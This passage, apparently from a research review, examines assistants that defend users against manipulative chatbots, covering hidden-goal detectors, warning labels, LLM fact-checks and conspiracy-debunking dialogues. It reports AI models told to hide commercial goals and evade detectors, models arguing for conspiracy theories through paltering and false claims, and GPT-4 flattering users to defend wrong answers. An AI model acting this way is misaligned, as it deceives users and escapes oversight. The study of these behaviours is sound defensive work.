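The DISARM pilot alone can't show how much each of these causes contributed. An experiment could separate them by giving some annotators clearer rules and others the chatbot's plan. If the plan raised agreement much more than the rules did, missing facts would be the main cause. If annotators still disagreed when given both, they would probably be disagreeing about manipulation itself.

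### True statements that leave something out

The chatbot selling Fund B misleads the user by leaving out the fee. Its messages contain no false claim, threat or appeal to guilt, so a tactic classifier has nothing to highlight. *CogManip* defines some of its strategies broadly enough to cover hidden steering, but a judge still needs evidence that something important is missing, and the chat alone may not provide it.

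*Resistance Against Manipulative AI*, an early study by Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (2024), shows how much outside information can help LLMs detect misleading quiz hints. One hint said the answer was not "Addams", which was misleading only because "Addams" was correct. When the models could also read the prompt used to generate each hint, GPT-4 detected every misleading hint and the open model Mixtral detected 93%. But many of those prompts explicitly asked for a false hint and gave the correct answer, information that an assistant defending a user will rarely have.

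Jiang and colleagues tested whether a detector could distinguish a push that a company had instructed from one that came from the model's own preferences. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The detector was trained on replies from assistants that had a goal but were not told to hide it, and it scored 94.9% on similar replies. When the instruction also told the assistant to hide the goal and sound balanced, the score fell to 61.2% for open models and 53.3% for commercial ones. The score was 48.0% when the assistant had to give only plain facts. On 50 replies with disguised goals, two human annotators were right only 56% and 66% of the time.

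The disguised replies do contain some clues. A detector trained on balanced-sounding replies with a hidden goal scored 95.5% on them. One trained on other styles, including other disguises, reached 79.8% on the plain-facts replies. It may be learning phrasing that these instructions produce, in which case a company could change its instructions until the clues disappeared. Finding a company's influence also doesn't establish that the advice is bad, since a company can instruct its assistant to recommend the right product. The experiment didn't include such cases, because the company's goal always opposed the model's own recommendation.

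The researchers' method of finding that recommendation gives some support for having a defender answer the user's question independently and compare the two recommendations. In 96% of the combinations of model and decision, the model recommended the same option consistently enough for the researchers to use it. In the airline example, the defender would reveal the problem this way without naming any tactic. The comparison would work less well for open-ended decisions, or when the defender lacks the relevant facts. In the example of the two funds, someone would still have to look up the fees.

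### Why a warden can help without naming the tactic

The LLM classifier in the DISARM pilot barely agreed with human labelers, yet the LLM warden more than halved the persuader's success rate. These results are compatible because the tasks differed. The classifier had to reproduce people's labels for individual replies, while the warden monitored a whole conversation about a known decision for signs that the user might be heading toward a bad choice.

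The warden's advice to an investor to stick to the calculations would have been just as useful whether it called the broker's behavior guilt, peer pressure or something else, but a classifier would be marked down for a wrong label. Gemini's results in *ChatbotManip* show a similar contrast. The model was far better at judging whether a whole conversation was manipulative than at naming the tactics used, even allowing for the high share of manipulative conversations.

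The warden is also limited to what the text shows. Its false alarms in the hiring task may have occurred because honest and dishonest consultants raise doubts in much the same words. A broker who gives only true, favorable facts and never pushes could get past both systems, unless the warden has enough information about the alternatives to flag what the broker has left out.

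## False alarms and the implied truth effect in warning labels

When a classifier misses a slanted recommendation, the user may take the missing flag as a sign that the message is safe. DISARM's tags, taken from the agent's own plan, largely avoided this problem. False alarms lead users to doubt honest messages or ignore flags.

Most of the evidence on false alarms and the implied truth effect comes from studies of warning labels on news. Researchers can usually establish whether a headline is true, so they can count false alarms and misses much more easily than they could with sales talk.

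### How readers interpret a missing label

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began marking some false stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied how such labels affect the stories that don't get one. A story may be unlabeled because it passed a check or because nobody checked it. A reader who thinks it might have passed has some reason to trust it more than if the platform had no labels.

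A simplified version of their model shows why. Let π be the reader's initial probability that a headline is true and c the chance that someone has checked it, and suppose that checkers never make mistakes. If only false headlines get labels, then

P(true | no label) = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − c)).

The implied truth effect is the tendency to trust content without a warning more because other content carries one. Suppose a headline has a 50% chance of being true and a 50% chance of being checked, and checkers label only the false ones. A missing label then raises the probability that the headline is true from 50% to 67%. If checkers also label true headlines, a missing label means that nobody has checked the headline, and the probability stays at 50%. The full model allows for checkers' errors and gives the same two results.

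Pennycook and colleagues first tested the implied truth effect on 5,271 Americans, who rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried Facebook's warning label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a label, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The effects were small, perhaps because many participants didn't notice the label.

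In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps. Another saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third saw those stamps plus a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
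| False headline, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headline, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, sharing of stamped false headlines fell by 13.7 points and sharing of unstamped ones rose by 6.4. If those effects stayed the same however many false headlines were stamped, labels would reduce the sharing of false news only if they covered more than 6.4 / (13.7 + 6.4), or about 32%, of false headlines. Pennycook and colleagues similarly warn that labeling fewer than a third could increase the spread of false news, though they add that the effect may be smaller if people believe most headlines go unchecked.

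The stamps helped overall in this experiment because they covered 75% of the false headlines. When stamped and unstamped headlines are averaged together, the gap in sharing between true and false headlines was 11 points without stamps, 23 with "FALSE" stamps and 26 with both kinds.

The participants' inference was also fairly sensible. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all headlines in the group without stamps. The same inference is mistaken if readers assume a platform checks most stories when it checks one in a hundred.

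### Later evidence on labels

The implied truth effect doesn't always appear. Katherine Clayton and colleagues tested similar labels in a study published in 2019 and found no change in the perceived accuracy of unlabeled headlines. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because perceived accuracy rose by about a hundredth of the rating scale in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, and a smaller study could easily have missed a rise of that size. The effect's size probably depends on how noticeable the labels are and how many items readers think someone has checked.

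There is much stronger evidence that labels reduce belief in the items they are attached to. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. Among the participants who trusted fact-checkers least, labels still reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%.

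The magazine The Psychologist reports two possible explanations for why warning labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. They may accept a particular label while remaining skeptical of fact-checkers in general, or they may worry about looking foolish for sharing a story marked as false. The second would explain why labels reduced sharing more than belief among the most distrustful people. But the experiments labeled a high proportion of the false posts, so they provide little evidence about a defensive assistant that catches only a few.

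Labels also seem to work outside surveys. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) studied notes that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. A note cut later growth in reposts by an estimated 55.1% for right-leaning posts and 41.8% for left-leaning ones. Speed matters, because a late note may draw attention back to a post that people had stopped sharing. These estimates cover only posts that received notes, so they don't measure whether readers came to trust posts without notes more.

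### How often flags and missing flags mislead

If 1% of messages are manipulative, a defensive assistant that catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest messages will be wrong most of the time it raises a flag. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag 90 manipulative ones and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

Better detection would hardly help. Even if the defender caught every manipulative message, only 17% of its flags would be correct, because nearly all the errors come from honest messages, which are the majority. To make half its flags correct while catching 90% of manipulative messages, the designer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

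Missing flags become the larger problem when manipulation is common and detection is poor. With base rate b, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the share of unflagged messages that are manipulative is

bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

Suppose 20% of messages are manipulative, and the defender catches half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Of 1,000 messages, it leaves 100 manipulative and 760 honest ones unflagged, so an unflagged message has an 11.6% chance of being manipulative. A reader who knows this should trust unflagged messages somewhat more than before, when the risk was 20%. But a reader who believes the defender catches 95% of manipulative messages will expect only 10 among 770 unflagged ones, or 1.3%, and so underestimate the risk by a factor of nine.

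Users are unlikely to correct this mistake from experience. They can investigate a flag and find it was wrong, but a successful manipulation that nobody flagged usually looks like an ordinary conversation.

### Fact-checks written by a language model

The stamps in these experiments were correct because the researchers already knew which headlines were false. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested a checker that made mistakes. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 about 20 true and 20 false political headlines and showed its answers to participants. It called 18 of the false headlines false and gave uncertain answers about the other two. It called three of the true headlines true and four false, and gave uncertain answers about the other 13.

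Some of the study's 2,159 American participants judged whether the headlines were accurate, while others said whether they would share them. Discernment is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 points lower when ChatGPT's answers appeared beside every headline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Human-written fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

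In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, one of the researchers wrote the human fact-checks. These always gave a clear and correct verdict and commented on the publisher's reliability, so they show what an accurate checker could achieve. ChatGPT gave no clear verdict on 15 of the 40 headlines. The comparison is therefore not a fair contest between humans and AI, and the researchers did not intend it as one.

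In a study by DeVerna and colleagues, belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when ChatGPT was unsure about them. The rise resembles the implied truth effect, in which people take the lack of a warning as a sign that a headline is true. ChatGPT called most false headlines false, so "unsure" was decent evidence that a headline was true, and 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. But DeVerna and colleagues report no similar rise in belief for those 13, so this explanation may be wrong. The rise for false headlines also comes from only two headlines.

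A newer experiment found much greater benefits from a better checker. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans discussed recent political headlines with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. The researchers made one version lean left and another lean right by varying the prompt and the news sites each could search. Both also had to consult fact-checking sites where possible. The chatbots correctly judged 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the version, the study and whether the headline was true.

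Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the chat. They used both versions in one study and chose one in the other.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both versions | Change in trust, chosen version |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

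A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as a correct one raised it. Ignoring answers of "unverifiable", the chatbot had to be right about true headlines roughly half the time to raise trust in them on average. GPT-5.1 was easily accurate enough, but ChatGPT 3.5 was not, because only three of its seven definite verdicts on true headlines were right. This may explain much of the difference between the two experiments, although He and colleagues also point out that their participants could ask questions, while DeVerna and colleagues showed theirs screenshots. The newer study had no group that rated the headlines twice without the chatbot, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

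Whether people saw a version of the chatbot as politically close or distant made little difference to how readily they accepted its correct verdicts that a headline was false. This is encouraging for defenders that have to contradict their users, but it also means a slanted defender could be quite persuasive when it is wrong.

Newer models can still raise many false alarms when they classify articles from the text alone. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models without web access 1,421 real articles about celebrities and 379 real articles on politics, crime and similar subjects. GPT-5.2 labeled 20.9% of the celebrity articles and 12.1% of the others as fake, and DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled 17.5% and 7.4% as fake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had very low rates for both kinds, so false alarms on this scale aren't inevitable, though a low rate alone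 doesn't prove skill, because a model that never flags anything would also have no false alarms.

DeepSeek caught 51.3% of fake celebrity articles. If 1% of celebrity articles were fake, about 3% of its flags would be correct. Its verdicts were also unstable. When Lai resubmitted the 249 wrongly flagged celebrity articles with the same prompt, DeepSeek called 94 of them real.

Telling DeepSeek to act as an expert in checking entertainment news corrected about half of the remaining false alarms without measurably reducing detection. The same instruction barely helped GPT-5.2. Rewriting celebrity stories more soberly didn't reliably help either model. In a sample of the errors, the models' output often described claims about someone's private life as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as unreliable in general. A defender might make the same mistake with a friend's message about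 a divorce, which is also emotional and hard to verify.

### Flags on emotional language and general warnings

A defender might flag manipulative wording instead of judging truth. In *Flagging Emotional Manipulation*, Jamieson, Hara and Akiyama (2025) studied how such warnings affect people's perceptions of health-related social media posts and their willingness to share them. Their premise is that software can't yet detect misinformation fully automatically, but can recognize features that often accompany it, such as emotionally manipulative language.

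A feature that is common in misinformation can still be a poor reason to flag a post. Suppose 10% of health posts are misleading, and emotionally charged language appears in 60% of those and 20% of the accurate ones. If software flagged every post with such language and recognized it perfectly, only a quarter of the flagged posts would be misleading. The rest would include many sincere posts by frightened patients and worried doctors.

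Emotional language may not even make false claims more convincing. In *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the finding stated in the title and note that earlier research often failed to separate a claim's wording from its content. Similarly, in the conversations Akbulut and colleagues studied, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. Flags on emotional posts might therefore mostly warn readers about claims they already doubted, while making unflagged, calmly worded falsehoods more believable through the implied truth effect.

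Readers may also mistake a warning about a post's wording for a judgment about whether the post is true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found a similar problem with AI labels, which make people doubt a headline even when it is true or written by a human, because they assume that AI wrote the whole article. Similarly, someone who sees an accurate post about vaccine side effects labeled "emotionally manipulative" could conclude that the side effects are invented.

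General warnings are even less selective. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes earlier research in which a general warning about false news also made true news seem less accurate, and reduced belief in false news less than specific labels did. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong which found that fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation can all make people more suspicious of information, whether or not it is true. The warden similarly made people less likely to follow honest assistants.

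Warnings might do less of this harm if they also mentioned how much information is honest. Hameleers and van der Meer's *Striking the balance between fake and real* compared warnings of this kind with ordinary ones. Among 1,105 Americans, neither kind had a direct overall effect on how well people distinguished true from false information.

### Habituation and reactance

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. It can happen even if every flag is correct, much as people stop noticing a ticking clock. False alarms add a second, more rational reason to ignore flags. When only 15% of flags are correct, a user who investigates ten of them will find nothing wrong with eight or nine, and may decide to stop checking.

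Nobody seems to have followed users of a defensive assistant long enough to measure habituation, but people's attention to labels is limited even in a single session. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), about 90% of participants remembered seeing warning labels, but on average they correctly recalled only 60% of the labeled headlines shortly afterward. *What the Neuroscience and Psychology of Magic Reveal about Misinformation* cites research in which readers noticed warnings but often ignored them if they could carry on without interruption.

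How often users read warnings can matter more than how often the defender detects manipulation. If a defender catches 90% of manipulative messages but its user reads only one warning in five, the user is effectively warned about 18% of those messages. A defender that catches only 50% would reach 40% if its user read four warnings in five. Interrupting users would make them read more of the warnings, but each false alarm would then take more of their time, and they might switch the defender off.

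Wood and Quinn proposed that forewarnings work against a persuader partly because of reactance, the urge to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom. With warning labels, people may instead resist the defender and believe the flagged claim more firmly.

There is some evidence that warning labels can backfire on highly partisan topics. In *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* (2024), 1,078 Americans saw four posts in which Donald Trump falsely alleged fraud in the 2020 election. Tags that called the claims disputed had little effect overall, but some Trump supporters found the claims more believable with a tag.

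But reactance doesn't seem to be the usual response. In both experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, labels worked better on false headlines that suited the reader's politics. The "FALSE" stamp cut sharing of these headlines from 33.7% to 16.7%, and sharing of headlines that favored the other side from 26.0% to 14.7%. Martel and Rand's results also suggest that distrust usually weakens a label's effect without reversing it. Reactance is probably most common when a flag challenges a conviction that someone has already defended in public, or when the user didn't choose the defender.

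### What designers can do

A defender could counter misplaced trust by stating which messages it has checked and roughly what share of manipulation it misses. In the example with a 20% base rate, this would correct the reader who thought the risk was 1.3%. But to measure the miss rate, the designer needs people to examine a random sample of unflagged messages, including private ones. A published list of what the defender doesn't check would also help manipulators.

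Disclosure may not be enough either. In the second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told participants that 75% of the headlines had been checked and that some unstamped ones had not. Even so, 38.3% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps later said that unstamped headlines had been checked and verified.

Adding "TRUE" stamps reduced that misunderstanding to 16.0% and eliminated the implied truth effect. But people became less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked (35.2%, compared with 40.9% without any stamps). A small newspaper or an unknown expert might lose readers because the checkers hadn't reached them yet. Stamping everything that passes a check also takes more work, and a wrong "TRUE" stamp can do harm, as it did when GPT-5.1 labeled false headlines true.

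Approval marks are an even greater problem for a defender against manipulation. A "checked" mark on the accurate but incomplete sales pitch for Fund B might reassure the user just when they should ask about the fee. A less misleading mark would list what the defender did and did not check, for example "figures correct, fees not compared". But such marks take longer to read, and people may notice only the word "correct".

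Designers can also grade flags by confidence, reserving the strongest wording for the clearest cases. This makes false alarms less damaging, but it also weakens correct flags. Clayton and colleagues found that "Disputed" lowered belief in false headlines less than "Rated false" did. People also interpret the middle grades inconsistently. In two studies by He and colleagues, a chatbot labeled a true headline unverifiable, and trust fell by 0.63 points in one study and rose by 0.19 in the other.

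An explanation may make a flag more credible. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated their trust in notes that explained what was wrong with a post at an average of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for simple flags from experts and 0.57 for simple flags from other users. The gain is modest, and asking users to read explanations is harder to justify if most flags are false alarms.

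A more radical option is to withhold the verdict until the user has decided. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyzes the data of DeVerna and colleagues, argues for combining the independent judgments of a person and an AI instead of giving the person the AI's advice. The AI's errors then can't influence the person's judgment. But the person has to judge every item without help and let a formula settle disagreements, which may be acceptable for sorting headlines but much less so for choosing where to put savings.

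Finally, designers can set the threshold for a flag by the cost of each error. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, and users respond to flags, the defender should flag a message when the probability that it is manipulative exceeds

F / (F + M).

If missing a dishonest message is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the defender should flag any message with more than about a 4.8% chance of being dishonest. It would then flag some messages that are 95% likely to be honest. That may suit a large bank transfer but not a small purchase, so the defender has to know what is at stake, which may require access to the user's finances. Someone also has to decide how bad each error is for that user.

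The formula also treats each flag separately, although one false alarm can make users ignore the next correct flag. F should include that loss, which raises the threshold. The size of the loss depends on how quickly people habituate to a defender they use every day, which can't be measured in a single session with a few dozen headlines.

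## Chatbots that argue against false beliefs, and the same method turned around

A debunking chatbot gives reasons and answers objections, whereas most warning labels give little more than a verdict. It can do this even long after the user has come to believe a false claim. These conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories more than most earlier methods did, but a chatbot instructed to promote conspiracy theories can increase belief in them by about as much.

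### How the debunking dialogues work

In the best-known experiments, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Each participant first described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them. The model summarized the description in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then gave the model the theory, the participant's reasons and the rating, and instructed it to persuade the participant that the theory was wrong. After three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, the participant rated the same sentence again. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats, and both groups knew they were talking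 to an AI.

The idea behind this procedure is that believers often know more about their theory than the skeptics they argue with, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence. A prepared rebuttal can easily miss the evidence that matters to a particular person, but the model can answer it directly.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months and detected no return of the belief. By contrast, the political conversations of Hackenburg and colleagues had lost more than half their effect after a month. The debunking effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who considered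 the theory extremely important to their worldview.

In 2026 the journal Science published an expression of concern about the article. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The main finding still looks sound. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and they still report a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Some of the more detailed figures above may have changed slightly, because they come from the original article.

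A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims from sample conversations and rated 127 of them true and one misleading. The check didn't cover what the model left out. It is also unclear what such a chatbot does when the user is right. About 1.2% of participants, roughly two dozen people, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. Their belief didn't fall on average, but the group was so small that the margin of error allows for anything from a large fall to a large rise.

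### Which ingredient matters

In *Just the facts*, a follow-up experiment with 1,297 people, the same three researchers varied the dialogue in eight ways. It still worked when participants knew the AI wanted to change their minds, when the AI wrote concisely, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence.

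The chatbot's facts have to address the person's own reasons for a belief, but it doesn't seem to need to know much else about the person. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Dialogues about each person's specific claim reduced belief more than a bare statement that the claim was wrong, and tailoring the arguments to the person's values made no significant difference. A debunking assistant could therefore work without a detailed user model, because users can explain what they believe and why in a few sentences.

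Evidence is mixed on whether it matters who delivers the facts. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. The label made no detectable difference. Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 for other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience.

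Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result with COVID-19 conspiracy theories in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 when they thought they were talking to a person, although the same model wrote the messages with the same prompt. Participants also saw the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people care more about the source when their health is at stake, and that the public has become warier of chatbots. A defensive assistant can't honestly pose as a person, so the 7.9-point drop is the relevant figure here.

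A defensive assistant could also be less effective if users suspect it of political bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who were given reason to think the chatbot was biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

Defenders will often face a conspiracy theory when it is only days old and good evidence is scarce. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested chatbot dialogues in this situation, with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The dialogues reduced belief more than a fixed fact sheet did. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes this approach as a way to reach people before a theory becomes entrenched.

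### The same conversation in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same method could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for or against it. Because both groups started near the middle of the belief scale, the researchers could compare the two directions fairly. In the first three experiments, fact-checks classified 91% of the theories as false.

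The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first two versions of GPT-4o were about equally effective at promoting and debunking. OpenAI's standard safeguards rarely stopped either version from promoting the theory, since both argued for it in 97% of conversations.

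On some other measures, debunking had a larger effect than promotion. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 7% that far. In the fourth experiment, participants were also asked to write a social media post about the theory. Debunking reduced the share who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points, while promotion increased it by at most 8.8 points with any of the models. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe.

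Participants had little sense that the promoting chatbot was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated it as less adversarial than the debunking chatbot and its arguments as stronger, and they considered the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI also rose more after conversations with the promoting chatbot. A pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, found higher ratings for the debunking chatbot, and the paper doesn't explain the conflict. The differences are modest either way, so users' opinions of a chatbot are a poor way to judge its honesty.

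### Correction afterward and a rule of accuracy

After the second rating, participants who had heard the case for the theory learned that the chatbot had misled them, and another instance of the model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

This result is encouraging for defensive assistants that step in late, but the conditions were close to ideal. The correcting model could target the exact false claims the user had heard, and it replied within minutes. The researchers also admitted the deception. A real assistant would have to convince the user that the first chatbot was dishonest, possibly while that chatbot argued back.

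In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This reduced the share of false claims in the promoting conversations from 22.8% to 5.9% and made the rise in belief about two-thirds smaller, while debunking worked about as well as before. In 14.8% of the promoting conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all. It often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, belief rose by roughly 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's effect. By a rough calculation from these figures, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the rule's benefit, and the model's failure to promote the theory accounts for the rest.

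The remaining effect came largely from paltering, the researchers' term for selecting or arranging true statements to mislead. Among the conversations in which the standard model promoted a belief, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. Requiring each claim to be accurate would do little about the chatbot that recommends Fund B without mentioning its fee.

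Developers can build a stricter rule into the model itself. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations in which it was told to, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. The other three models in the fourth experiment complied at least 88% of the time. When promoting a theory, Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, even though 40.7% of Claude's claims were false, compared with 88.6% of Gemini's. The models differ in other ways too, but this fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that fabricated information didn't make a model more persuasive.

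### A second answer beside the first

If a persuader can mislead people with true claims, a defender has to supply the information the persuader leaves out. Chandler's *TruthBot* describes a prototype that answers the user's questions separately and shows its answers beside the first chatbot's. It is prompted to give the strongest evidence on every side, the state of expert opinion and any important facts the user might overlook, and to say so when the evidence clearly favors one side. Another model, the Manipulation Guesser, then compares the two transcripts and judges whether the first chatbot was manipulative.

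Chandler ran 18,000 conversations about 15 statements, on subjects from vaccine safety to economic sanctions. Language models played every part, including the user, who started at 50 on a 100-point scale and gave a new rating after three turns. Without TruthBot, a manipulative chatbot moved simulated users 19 to 27 points away from the position that Chandler considered best supported. TruthBot reduced this shift by 30% to 71% in five of the six combinations of models and reversed it in the sixth. With TruthBot, helpful chatbots kept 95% to 127% of their effect, perhaps because TruthBot adds information, whereas a warden adds a warning.

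Results varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. In one combination, simulated users who faced a manipulative chatbot moved 31.5 points toward accepting that vaccines are safe when TruthBot was present. On the health effects of 5G, TruthBot reduced the harmful shift only from 34.4 points to 32.5. Chandler concludes that the method works best where scientists clearly agree, but the 5G result doesn't fit that explanation well. On economic sanctions, even the helpful chatbot moved users 23.8 points away from the answer marked as correct, which is a reason to question the answer key.

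The Manipulation Guesser caught at least 94% of the manipulative conversations. Its precision and recall imply that it also flagged between 8% and 78% of the honest ones, depending on the models. Even at 8%, only about one flag in five would be correct if 2% of conversations were manipulative. The test was also easier than real use would be. The honest chatbots had instructions to be balanced and the manipulative ones to argue for one side, so the Guesser may have learned only to recognize one-sidedness and might well flag an honest adviser with a firm opinion.

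No people took part, and Chandler acknowledges that human users may respond differently. In the warden study, simulated users followed the defender's advice unusually closely, so TruthBot may protect people less than these figures suggest.

### Models that defend their answers

Users can also try to check a chatbot by questioning it. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, a summary by Walsh published by the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes management consultants doing this. It is based on *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a paper by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and three colleagues. The researchers followed 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. They logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

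When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, its replies added apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its reasoning and its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

The model had no hidden goal in this task. Some of the pattern may be harmless, since a person who asks for a justification should expect one, and a correct answer is worth defending. But the model defended wrong answers too. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond to challenges differently.

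The researchers recommend that employees check facts outside the chat and ask for neutral, academic replies. They also recommend that companies run "judge agents", separate models that criticize the first model's output and raise counterpoints. The researchers did not test these judges, but results from the warden, a similar design, suggest that a separate critic can help.

However, a judge that talks to users could end up doing the same. A user who doubts a warning and asks the judge to justify it might get a stream of statistics and reassurance. One precaution would be to have the judge give its reasons once, in enough detail for the user to check them elsewhere, and then not argue the point.

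### The defender as a channel of influence

A defender that can talk people out of false beliefs also has considerable power over their other beliefs, partly because it chooses which claims to answer. Suppose it thoroughly rebuts misleading pitches for Fund B but lets equally misleading pitches for Fund C pass. Every rebuttal could be accurate, and the user would still be more likely to buy Fund C. The user would have trouble noticing, because checking the rebuttals they see wouldn't reveal the ones the defender left out.

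The defender also chooses how to state the question in dispute. In the 2024 experiments, the model reduced each participant's theory to one sentence before the argument began. In the first experiment, this summary was inaccurate for 3.6% of the people who gave an initial rating. Those participants could spot the mistake because they had just written the original. A user who asks for help with a confusing sales pitch is less able to spot such a mistake. If the defender turns "Should I buy this fund?" into "Are this fund's fees too high?", it has settled much of the answer before presenting any evidence.

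People are also likely to consult a defender when they are unsure, and a conversation can then change their beliefs a lot. The participants in the 2026 experiments were all unsure about their theory, and one conversation with a model that was free to lie raised their belief in it by 12 to 23 points, except when the model was GPT-5.2. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction. Users who install a defender presumably trust it more than a stranger's chatbot, so a provider with other motives could mislead them especially easily.

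Newspapers and doctors also have this kind of influence, and few people would give them up because of it. Unlike them, a defender can take part in almost every decision, and its provider can change how it argues with all of its users at once. Its designers can limit the danger in several ways.

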